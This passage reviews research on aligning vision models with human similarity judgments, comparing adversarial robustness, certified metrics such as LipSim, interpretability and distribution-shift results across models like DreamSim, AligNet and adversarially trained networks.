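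Linsley and colleagues also examined where the attacks altered the image. In harmonized networks, the changes fell on features people use, such as a monkey's face, and matched ClickMe maps better than in any other network tested. Attacks on the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, changed the background at least as much as the object. The researchers argue that a large change to an important feature would make an attack less useful because people would notice it more easily and be affected by it too.

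They did not test this argument on people, and it would not apply to an automatic filter whose decisions nobody checks. The location of the changes is also partly a direct result of the training, because each step of an ℓ2 attack follows the gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to be strongest where people clicked.

Adversarial training does not produce the same match with people. In the earlier survey of importance maps by Fel and colleagues, none of the 13 networks trained to resist noise or attacks matched people's maps as well as the harmonized networks did.

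Scaling up also seems to make models more tolerant of attacks, without human data. Across the survey, more accurate networks took larger alterations to fool (a correlation of 0.70), and the most accurate, a giant vision transformer, rivalled the adversarially trained ResNets. However, the attacks on it mostly altered regions that people ignore. Part of its advantage may also come from measuring alterations by their ℓ2 norm. The transformer takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, and the same change to every pixel has an ℓ2 norm 1.5 times as large at that size as at 224 × 224.

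### Using monkey brain recordings instead

A method closely related to direct alignment trains networks to match neural activity. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, cite a 2022 study in which Dapello and colleagues aligned a network's representations with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. They reported that this improved both agreement with human behaviour and robustness to attacks. This is evidence that biological data can help with attacks, but it comes from neural recordings and may not extend to similarity judgments.

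The robustness that IT can provide may also be limited. According to Linsley and colleagues, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarially trained networks and IT neurons tolerate similar perturbations. If so, a network that copied IT perfectly would not necessarily resist attacks better than an adversarially trained one. People might still be more robust than individual IT neurons, because later stages of the brain can combine many neurons' responses.

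Hoak and colleagues looked for a more general link between resembling biological vision and resisting attacks. They ran AutoAttack on 118 networks and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks of neural responses, behaviour and performance. They limited the attacks to small changes of at most a quarter, a half or one brightness step out of 255, because larger limits would have left too few differences between networks.

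A high average score for human-likeness is a poor guide to whether a network can withstand attacks. Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average behavioural alignment explained 7% at the smallest limit. At the two larger limits, it had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

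Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that test whether a network classifies by shape or texture. Adversarial training may partly explain the link, since it is known to increase reliance on shape. The survey compares existing networks, so it cannot show whether training a network to score higher on these benchmarks would make it more robust.

### How easily attacks fool learned similarity metrics

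Attacks on metrics trained on NIGHTS give more direct evidence about similarity judgments. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim and the three fine-tuned models related to it. The attack altered only the reference image, to try to make the metric choose whichever of the two variations people had found less similar.

The table shows how often each metric still agreed with people under attacks at four ℓ2 limits. Guessing would score 50%, so a score near zero means the attacker reversed almost every answer. The last row is LipSim, the team's own metric.

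| Metric | No attack | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO, tuned on NIGHTS | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

On a 224 × 224 image, a limit of 0.5 allows an average change of about a third of one brightness step per colour value. Changes this small pushed DreamSim below chance, even though it was the metric that agreed best with people on unaltered images. DreamSim was also easier to fool than DINO alone, perhaps because an attacker can exploit whichever of its three networks is weakest.

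In a second test, the researchers altered 500 ImageNet photographs to move their representations as far as possible, with a limit of 1. Each altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but the DreamSim distance between the two averaged about 0.6. Unaltered pictures that far apart show clearly different things.

Training on NIGHTS did almost nothing to protect models against attacks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked models before and after this fine-tuning, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. Under attack, fine-tuning raised DINO's agreement with human judgments from 1.1% to 3.6%, while two CLIP models stayed at 0.0%.

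AligNet is harder to judge, because Muttenthaler and colleagues tested its robustness to distribution shift but did not attack it. Its training targets, like those of DreamSim, cover only unaltered images, so there is no strong reason to expect much protection against attacks. Attacking the same student models before and after AligNet training would settle this.

### A metric with a guaranteed limit

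LipSim addresses the problem by limiting L. Each layer of its network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a change of size ‖δ‖ in the image can move the representation by at most ‖δ‖. The network then scales its vectors to length 1, which limits the change in the distance d between two images:

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖

DreamSim's networks do not have this property, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the new network to reproduce DreamSim's vectors on ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS. Human judgments therefore influenced the new network twice, through DreamSim and through the fine-tuning.

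The design also provides a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change a given answer. For a reference x with variations x₀ and x₁, that size is

R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

Suppose the two distances are 0.40 and 0.30, and the vectors for the variations are 0.5 apart. Then R is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.5 = 0.2, so no attack with an ℓ2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the choice.

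Such proofs cover only small changes. For the version in the table, 62.9% of answers were both correct and certified at a limit of 0.14, but only 11.2% were at 0.42. The attack at the larger limit of 0.5 left 82.9% correct. The true robustness lies between the share of answers certified and the share still correct under attack, and here the gap is wide.

Increasing the margin in the hinge loss from 0.2 to 0.5 raised the certified share at 0.42 from 11.2% to 23.5%, but reduced accuracy without an attack from 85.6% to 82.9%. A larger margin trains the network to separate the two distances further, which increases R. The guarantee also reduces agreement with people, since even the most accurate version scored about ten points below DreamSim.

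Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant, L, may also make its explanations more human-like. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports a link between the robustness of networks with L = 1 and how well their explanations match human reasoning.

### Combining adversarial training with human judgments

Croce and colleagues tried adversarial training followed by ordinary fine-tuning on NIGHTS. For the first stage, they used a method called FARE, which minimises

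max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and φ is a copy trained to give an altered image nearly the same vector that φ₀ gives the unaltered one. The method needs no labels, and because the new vectors stay close to the original ones, a robust CLIP encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder. The researchers used ImageNet photographs and limited the alterations to 4/255.

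The next table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS for each combination of the two kinds of training. Both attacks took 100 steps. The second used an ℓ2 limit of 3, which adversarial training had not included.

| Model and training | No attack | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, ℓ2 limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, neither | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NIGHTS only | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE only | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
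| FARE, then NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| DINO ViT-B, neither | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| NIGHTS only | 94.5% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| FARE only | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| FARE, then NIGHTS | 95.0% | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Adversarial training provided nearly all the protection. It also raised agreement with human judgments on unaltered images, by 3.4 points for this CLIP model and 0.7 for DINO, even though it used no similarity judgments. The researchers suggest that it suppresses faint features with little meaning and leaves those that people notice. Training on NIGHTS then brought agreement close to DreamSim's 96.2%.

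Surprisingly, the ordinary fine-tuning increased robustness in models that had already had adversarial training. Croce and colleagues speculate that NIGHTS can be solved with a small number of features, and that fine-tuning reduces the weight of the less robust ones. The hinge loss may also explain the increase. It widens the gap between the two distances, so an attack has to move the reference further to reverse the choice, much as a larger margin helped LipSim. Neither explanation requires the answers to come from people. Fine-tuning on the robust model's own choices for the same images would test how much the human judgments add.

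The protection does not seem to come from gradient masking. More attack steps hardly reduced accuracy, an attack that used no gradients did no better, and sufficiently large alterations brought accuracy to zero, as expected. The combined models also resisted attacks much better than LipSim. The best of the three LipSim versions that Croce and colleagues tested kept 32.8% accuracy at 4/255. But unlike LipSim, the robust CLIP and DINO models have no proof that a stronger attack would fail.

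The benefit was smaller on BAPPS, the set of distorted image patches. The combined CLIP model agreed with people on 74.9% of unaltered BAPPS triplets but on only 30.2% of those altered within the 4/255 limit. Adversarial training also reduced CLIP's accuracy on ordinary classification.

The combination has drawbacks outside NIGHTS, as shown by a test on detecting pornographic images, where attackers have a real motive. The researchers used each metric to find the most similar picture in a labelled collection. An attacker who knew the metric but not the collection could change each colour value by up to 8/255 to try to make the detector classify an image as safe.

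DreamSim detected 95.6% of the unaltered pornographic images and 5.4% of the altered ones. Robust CLIP detected 92.2% of the unaltered images and 75.0% of the altered ones. Training Robust CLIP on NIGHTS raised detection of altered images to 78.8% but lowered detection of unaltered images to 85.0%. It also lowered the share of ordinary safe images recognised as safe from 88.6% to 78.4%.

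## Does agreement on one human measure carry over to others?

The attack tests showed that a model can agree with people about how whole images compare and still react to changes people cannot see. A model can also match people on one measure but not on another. Robust classifiers respond to many of the changes people notice, but place category boundaries differently than people do. Knights made a transformer's attention map more human-like while its answers hardly changed. Training can even raise one score and lower another, as it did when Muttenthaler and colleagues re-weighted ViT-S to fit the THINGS choices. Its score on THINGS rose by about 11 points, but its agreement with people on class-boundary triplets fell from 92.2% to 85.3%.

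### Judgments of distortion

BAPPS, the set of distorted image patches, is very different from the object categories that AligNet teaches. Two of its six parts use distortions, and the other four use the output of image-processing algorithms such as deblurring. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested five AligNet students on BAPPS before and after fine-tuning.

Of the 30 before-and-after comparisons, 27 changed by less than one percentage point. By contrast, AligNet raised ViT-B's score on THINGS by about 25 points. Most of the small changes on BAPPS were improvements, but DINOv1's agreement with people fell slightly on both kinds of distortion, from 85.2% to 84.9% on those made by neural networks and from 60.3% to 59.4% on traditional ones. DINOv1 improved on the algorithm outputs, where one part rose from 63.8% to 65.6%. DINOv2 did not change significantly on either group.

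There is little reason to expect training on object meaning to fix a model's judgments of distortion. Every AligNet triplet contains three different photographs, so the loss never compares two distorted versions of the same photograph. A model can learn to group a lizard with a fish without learning whether blur or noise visibly degrades a photo of a lizard more.

Following the original BAPPS method, the researchers also compared patches using the first five transformer layers, which AligNet barely targets because its loss depends on the final vector. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning did not damage the early layers, but it doesn't show whether the final vector became better or worse for judging distortion.

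### Whether people can understand a model's features

Many researchers hope that human-aligned models will also be easier to understand. Colin and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea by comparing six vision transformers on whether people can tell what each model's features respond to.

A single number in a model's vector often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model. This small network rewrites the vector for each image patch as a combination of 38 features from a list of several thousand. Ideally, each feature responds to only one thing, such as a wheel. The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and selected the three features that mattered most to how the model classified that photograph, which gave 1,677 trials per model.

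In each trial, a participant saw a synthetic image that strongly activated the feature, nine photographs that also did so, and heatmaps showing where the feature responded in them. The participant then clicked on the place in a new photograph where the feature should respond. The score depends on p, the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap that are no hotter than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for a pixel of average heat:

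score = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) if p ≥ m, and 0.5 − 0.5 (m − p)/m otherwise

If m is 0.6, a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.875 and one with p = 0.3 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, whether the feature responds in one small spot or across half the image.

An older test asked people which of two images activated a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could partly solve it by elimination. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% by chance. Asking people to click on a location instead removes this shortcut.

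The next table gives the median click scores and each model's agreement on THINGS and NIGHTS, from Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026).

| Model | Click score | THINGS (coarse-grained) | NIGHTS (fine-grained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
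| DINOv2 ViT-B | 71.0% | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 79.6% | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 79.7% | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 71.4% | 40.8% | 85.1% |

Click scores correlated strongly with agreement on THINGS (0.84), negatively with agreement on NIGHTS (−0.41), and only weakly with agreement with people on which image regions are important (0.14). In a second task, participants described features in their own words. The plausibility of these descriptions and the agreement between participants followed the same pattern, and each had a correlation of 0.85 with agreement on THINGS. Together, the two tasks had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

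The evidence for a link with coarse-grained agreement is weaker than these correlations suggest. The paper calls 0.84 a rank correlation, but the scores in the table give that value only as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Their rank correlation is 0.77, which is not statistically significant with only six models. With the coarse-grained triplets in Levels, the correlation was 0.71, also not significant. The NIGHTS scores span only about four points, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

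The THINGS scores also conflict with earlier ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured 51.2% for DINOv2 and 34.9% for a supervised ViT-B, the reverse of their order in the table. Four of the models have counterparts in that study, and its THINGS scores rank them in the opposite order to the click scores. The supervised networks may have been trained on different data in the two studies, which can change THINGS scores considerably. That is less likely for DINOv2, because it is a published model, so the two teams probably computed its similarities differently. The link between coarse-grained agreement and interpretability may depend on how similarity is computed.

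How localized a feature's response is within the image was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. This is probably because a feature that responds to one small region gives people something definite to look for.

### Does alignment make features easier to understand?

A correlation across models can't isolate the effect of alignment, because the models also differ in other ways. Comparing one model before and after training on human judgments is a more direct test. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS, and included DINOv3 as a second unaligned model. The analysis covered answers from 119 people.

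The median score rose from 71.2% for the original DINOv2 to 86.8% for the aligned version. DINOv3 scored 78.1%, and the aligned model was significantly better than both. The fine-tuning also raised agreement on NIGHTS from 86.8% to 95.5% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%.

Training on fine-grained judgments made features much easier to locate, even though fine-grained agreement did not predict click scores across the six models. But the fine-tuned model's 95.5% is far outside the range of those six models, so their correlation is weak evidence about the effect of such a large change. Fine-tuning also made features more localised, and localised features were the easiest to find in the larger comparison. Human judgments may therefore have helped by changing where features respond rather than by making their meaning more human.

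The paper also describes the aligned features as visually less rich. Simpler features are easier to find but may carry less information about the object, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation, but it comes from one model and one kind of human judgment. Colin and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv2 on the same images with answers from a model, so the images or the training procedure could have produced some of the effect. They also did not test a model before and after training on coarse-grained judgments. That test is the most obvious follow-up to the correlation with THINGS, and AligNet's public models would allow it.

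### Similarity depends on context

If a model represents each image with a fixed vector, the similarity between any two images is also fixed, and psychologists have long doubted that people judge similarity this way. As Born and colleagues recount, Amos Tversky argued in 1977 against treating similarity as a distance, because people's judgments change with the context and the direction of the comparison. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict judgments very well if the weights on the dimensions vary with the context.

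Fixed similarities can produce choices that change with the third image. For example, a fixed representation can pair milk with a tomato when the third object is a table, but with wine when the third object is wine, as long as milk is closer to wine than to the tomato, and closer to the tomato than to the table. A fixed representation fails when people give different answers about the same three images.

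This can happen with the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart from the earlier example. Suppose two numbers describe how strongly each picture shows an animal and a vehicle, with the dog at (1, 0), the cart at (0.8, 1) and the canoe at (0, 1). The cart and canoe have the highest dot product, at 1, compared with 0.8 for the dog and cart and 0 for the dog and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer makes people pay more attention to animals, they pick the canoe instead, and no fixed set of similarities can produce both answers.

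Born and colleagues solve this by letting the context image choose the weights. In the toy example, a deer might double the weight of the first number and halve that of the second. The similarity of dog and cart then rises to 1.6, that of cart and canoe falls to 0.5, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. In the real model, the added layer produces a matrix B_c with 16 or 32 rows, and the weighting matrix is

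A_c = B_cᵀB_c

The model can therefore emphasise only a few directions at a time, but these can differ between contexts. A penalty keeps A_c close to the identity matrix, which would leave the similarities unchanged. The researchers trained this layer and an ordinary linear transformation together on about a million human trials, using photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

| Model | Before fitting | Fixed transformation | With context |
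|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

AligNet's gains carry over to another set of human judgments, as the first column shows. The supervised ViT improved by 19 points without any fitting to the new task. But context added roughly 9 points to each AligNet model, about as much as it added to the original models. So training on how people relate objects in general did not teach the models how context changes those relations.

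Context improved accuracy by 11% to 17% relative to the fixed transformation. Besides the bias in how the researchers built the triplets, the size of the added layer may have inflated this gain. The layer has at least 9.4 million weights, compared with about 590,000 in the fixed transformation's matrix. Training the layer with context images from the wrong trials would show how much of the gain comes from the extra weights.

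The method also covers only part of what psychologists mean by context. Because A_c is symmetric, the similarity of a dog to a wolf always equals that of a wolf to a dog, so the model cannot reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky described. The model does not account for a person's goals or the trials they have just seen.

Context also affects the training data. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected similarity judgments of pathology images and household items while varying the context of the rating task. Vision models trained on the different sets of judgments performed very differently. The conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but part of what a model learns from a dataset like THINGS may reflect how the experiment presented the images. Developers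 could model the context, as Born and colleagues do, or try to remove its influence from the judgments before training.

### Whose judgments a model learns

People who see the same images in the same context still disagree, and some of these differences are probably stable. A model trained on their pooled answers learns a compromise between their judgments.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* compares DreamSim with eight people who each arranged the same 100 photographs so that similar ones lay close together. DreamSim's similarity scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.245 with the individual arrangements, although DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS triplets. The two figures use different scales, and NIGHTS excludes the triplets on which people disagree.

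The researchers then adapted DreamSim to each person k by learning a weight for each of its 1,792 features:

s_k(i, j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j)

Here e_i and e_j are DreamSim's vectors for the two images, w_k is the person's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. They learned the weights from 80 photographs and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with different splits. The average correlation rose to 0.314, and the model improved for all eight people. A short session with one person can therefore personalise a general metric, but most of the variation in that person's judgments remained unexplained.

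The same team used the two versions of DreamSim to fine-tune models that predict each participant's brain activity from an image. Fine-tuning with the general version raised the models' average correlation with their own participant's judgments from 0.192 to 0.287, and the personalised version raised it to 0.377. The team also tested whether people with similar judgments had models with similar representations. The correlation was 0.508 with the personalised version, but −0.099 and not significant with the general version. Average agreement can therefore improve even when the models don't capture how people differ, although eight participants are too few to show how large these differences are in the wider population.

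Cultural differences are harder to assess because the main datasets were not designed to measure them. The participants in Levels were online workers aged 18 to 50 who were fluent in English. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. Every model trained with AligNet takes on the structure of the same pooled dataset. If people in other cultures group foods or tools differently, the usual benchmarks would not show it, because the benchmark answers and the training data come from similar participants.

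### Whether full agreement is a sensible goal

No model can agree fully with everyone. If two people choose different odd ones out in the same triplet and context, a model can match at most one of them. Some human judgments also conflict with what a developer wants from a model. For example, people notice blur when they compare two copies of a picture, but a classifier should usually ignore it.

Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgment contains errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement may not always be desirable in a technical system. How much this matters depends on the system's purpose. Born and colleagues note that developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. If such a model predicts which of two compressed photographs people will prefer, human judgment defines the right answer, and the model should reproduce it, including its inconsistencies. A model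 that sorts tissue samples for diagnosis has to identify the disease correctly. If untrained raters grouped the samples by stain colour, and the disease showed only in cell shape, closer agreement with the raters would make the diagnosis worse.

The researchers suggest finding ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections. Pooling many people's answers helps with random slips, and training on probabilities preserves genuine uncertainty. Neither corrects a mistake that most people share, because nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. Detecting shared mistakes requires a separate standard, such as a laboratory result for the tissue samples.

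## Which route improves generalization most, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The AligNet appendix comes closest to comparing the routes directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues list their ViT-B results alongside a survey's results for other training methods. In the table, "ordinary" means training on ImageNet labels. A model trained with MAE first learns to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs.

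| Training of ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 61.6 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 68.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary, then AligNet | 77.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 82.8 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

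The ordinary model with AligNet scores higher than the adversarially trained model on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-V2 and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. The adversarially trained model scores 10.5 points higher on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. It scores 2.3 points lower than the ordinary model on ImageNet and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A.

MAE does better than either of them on ordinary photographs and ImageNet-A, without using any similarity judgments or extra photographs. SigLIP with AligNet has the best score on ImageNet-R, but AligNet slightly lowered SigLIP's accuracy on that test, so the high score comes from SigLIP's pretraining.

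Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet is on average neither significantly better nor worse than adversarial training, and describe its gains as comparable to those of methods designed for robustness to distribution shift. But adversarial training is designed to resist attacks and often reduces robustness to distribution shift, so it is a weak baseline for performance on shifted images.

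### Why the table cannot settle the matter

The first four rows come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models. The last two come from the AligNet team's own tests, which measured something different.

The clearest sign is the ImageNet-C column, where AligNet seems to raise the ordinary model's score from 34.3 to 72.3, although its average gain on that test was only 1.8 points. Part of the explanation is that the survey's figure is not an accuracy. Liu and colleagues divide a model's error on each of the 15 types of damage by AlexNet's error on the same type, average the ratios and subtract the result from 1:

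score = 1 − (1/15) Σ E(model, type) / E(AlexNet, type)

A score of 34.3% means the model makes about 66% as many errors as AlexNet. If AlexNet mislabels roughly 80% of the damaged images, the model mislabels about 53%, for an accuracy of about 47%.

That still leaves a gap of 25 points. If AligNet's 72.3 is an ordinary accuracy, the same conversion gives a score of about 65 on the survey's scale. This would equal the best of the survey's 55 models, a much larger transformer pretrained on ten times as many photographs. But that transformer classified 56% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 15% for the AligNet model. The two are unlikely to be equally robust to image damage, so the teams probably also differed in how they damaged the images or averaged the results.

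Other columns have less obvious problems. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on it, whereas the survey tested complete classifiers. They also applied AligNet to a different network from the ordinary ViT-B in the first row. The two rows differ by 7.4 points on ImageNet-R, but AligNet's average gain on that test was only 1.4, so much of the difference may have existed before they applied AligNet.

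Finally, the models in the table had unequal training resources. The adversarially trained model learned from ImageNet alone, while the AligNet model learned from a SigLIP teacher and so gained some of the benefits of scale. The table has no row for a student of the unaligned teacher, which would show how much of the difference came from human judgments.

### What adversarial training does to shifted images

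The survey is a fairer test of adversarial training because it tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 11 networks in the same way. The next table shows four of these networks, using the survey's own score for ImageNet-C.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 0.1% → 2.6% | 35.4% → 40.3% | 23.3 → 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% → 77.1% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 51.3% → 56.8% | 53.2 → 38.8 |
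| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 35.8% → 13.1% | 46.6% → 53.5% | 45.6 → 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 73.4% | 11.4% → 8.9% | 32.8% → 50.7% | 34.3 → 36.6 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell in all 11 networks, by 2.4 to 11.4 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell in all but ResNet-50, whose ordinary version scores near zero because Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose in ten of the 11 networks.

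Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the features that adversarial training leaves intact. They blurred images until only coarse structure remained, then restored finer detail step by step. The adversarially trained models needed less detail to classify an image correctly. A sketch of a dog keeps the dog's outline but not its fur, so a model that relies on coarse structure has an advantage. The same features help less with an unusual viewpoint or an uncommon object, where the outline changes.

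ViT-B is the only one of the 11 networks whose ImageNet-C score improved with adversarial training, and it lost the least clean accuracy. The AligNet comparison therefore used the architecture for which adversarial training looks best. Liu and colleagues suggest that the altered images act as extra training data for ViT, which needs more examples because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images than the other architectures. The normally trained ViT-B had much room to improve, since the same architecture reached 83.6% accuracy with MAE pretraining.

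How much clean accuracy a network loses when trained to resist attacks also depends on the training recipe. For a smaller Swin network, adding two standard augmentations (random distortions, and blends of two photographs and their labels) raised clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.4% and accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 54.9%. An inefficient recipe can therefore make the loss from robustness look larger than it has to be.

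Adversarial training still lowered accuracy on ordinary images when it started from a stronger network. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin-B that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It reached 77.5% on ordinary images, compared with 85.1% for the pretrained network without adversarial training and 76.6% for a Swin-B adversarially trained from scratch. For ViT-B, starting from CLIP gave lower accuracy than starting from scratch, both on ordinary images (69.0% versus 74.7%) and under attack (42.8% versus 49.7%). Liu and colleagues attribute these results to forgetting.

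### How much scale contributes

Training on more data improved accuracy on shifted images much more than either of the other routes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ViT-B's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.6% on ImageNet, from 11.4% to 44.5% on ImageNet-A and from 32.8% to 56.8% on ImageNet-R. AligNet's largest gain on ImageNet-A was 9.5 points.

Without extra pretraining data, increasing ViT's size made little difference to its robustness. ViT-L has more than three times as many weights as ViT-B, but when both were trained only on ImageNet, their scores on these three tests differed by less than a point. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, ViT-L was clearly better, scoring 56.1% on ImageNet-A against ViT-B's 44.5%. In the ConvNeXt family, larger networks were somewhat more robust even without the extra data, so the benefit of size also depends on the architecture.

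The same pretraining does not replace adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it made ViT more robust but Swin less robust, and Liu and colleagues found that all the models without adversarial training were relatively weak.

If more data improves shift robustness this much, direct alignment might become unnecessary as models improve. The AligNet results seem to offer evidence both for and against this. Among the ImageNet classifiers, larger students gained more in few-shot learning.

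Among models trained on images and text, however, the stronger ones gained less. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied AligNet to base-sized versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, a newer model trained on the same data source as SigLIP but with several combined objectives. CLIP, the weakest of the three, generally gained the most but stayed below SigLIP. SigLIP2 was the strongest and gained the least, though it still improved in most few-shot learning tests and most BREEDS tests. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, the effect on SigLIP2 was negligible or negative.

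The two patterns are compatible if models with weaker starting representations gain more. The larger ImageNet classifiers had the most room to improve, and across all the students on BREEDS, those with lower starting scores improved more.

SigLIP2 may also have gained little because its teacher was an older SigLIP model. Similarly, DINOv1 gained nothing on fine-grained triplets from a teacher that was worse at them. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as the teacher, which would test this explanation.

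AligNet seems to add something beyond the teacher's existing knowledge. The original teacher network also improved on all four BREEDS tests when fine-tuned on the AligNet triplets. The labels came from a re-weighted version of the teacher itself, so it could not have gained by copying a stronger network. The new information came from the human judgments and the choice of triplets, although the experiment does not separate their effects.

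Better pretraining therefore leaves less room for direct alignment to improve performance on shifted versions of ImageNet, but it has not similarly reduced the room to improve agreement with people. Even AligNet's teacher, a large image-text model, agreed poorly with people on THINGS before re-weighting.

### Is moderate agreement worse than none?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested the value of agreement with humans by comparing many existing models. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, they argue that the relation between agreement and few-shot learning performance is U-shaped, with the most and the least human-like models doing better than those in between.

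Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher sees a new object and tells a student where it belongs by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the car?" If the two organise objects differently, some answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the share of questions on which they disagree. Each answer then carries, on average,

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

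bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With no disagreement, C is 1. At ε = 0.1, C is 0.53 and the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers. At ε = 0.3, it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at ε = 0.5 the answers are useless because they are right only half the time. Beyond that point, C rises again. A student that disagrees on 90% of questions can reverse every answer and do as well as one that disagrees on 10%.

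The researchers then compared 491 ImageNet models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. One of their three measures of agreement was the ordinary correlation between the models' similarities and the human judgments. The table shows average accuracy for the five models with the highest correlation, the five closest to the average correlation and the five with the lowest.

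| Agreement with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Middle five | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest five | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The other two measures of agreement gave the same order. In few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, the most human-like models also did best, and models with agreement far above or below average tended to do better than those near the average.

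These groups are small and differ in other ways besides their agreement with people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that all the BEiT models had very low agreement but high few-shot accuracy, so a few unusual model families could produce much of the upturn at the low end. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet raised both agreement and few-shot accuracy, which could explain part of the upturn at the high end.

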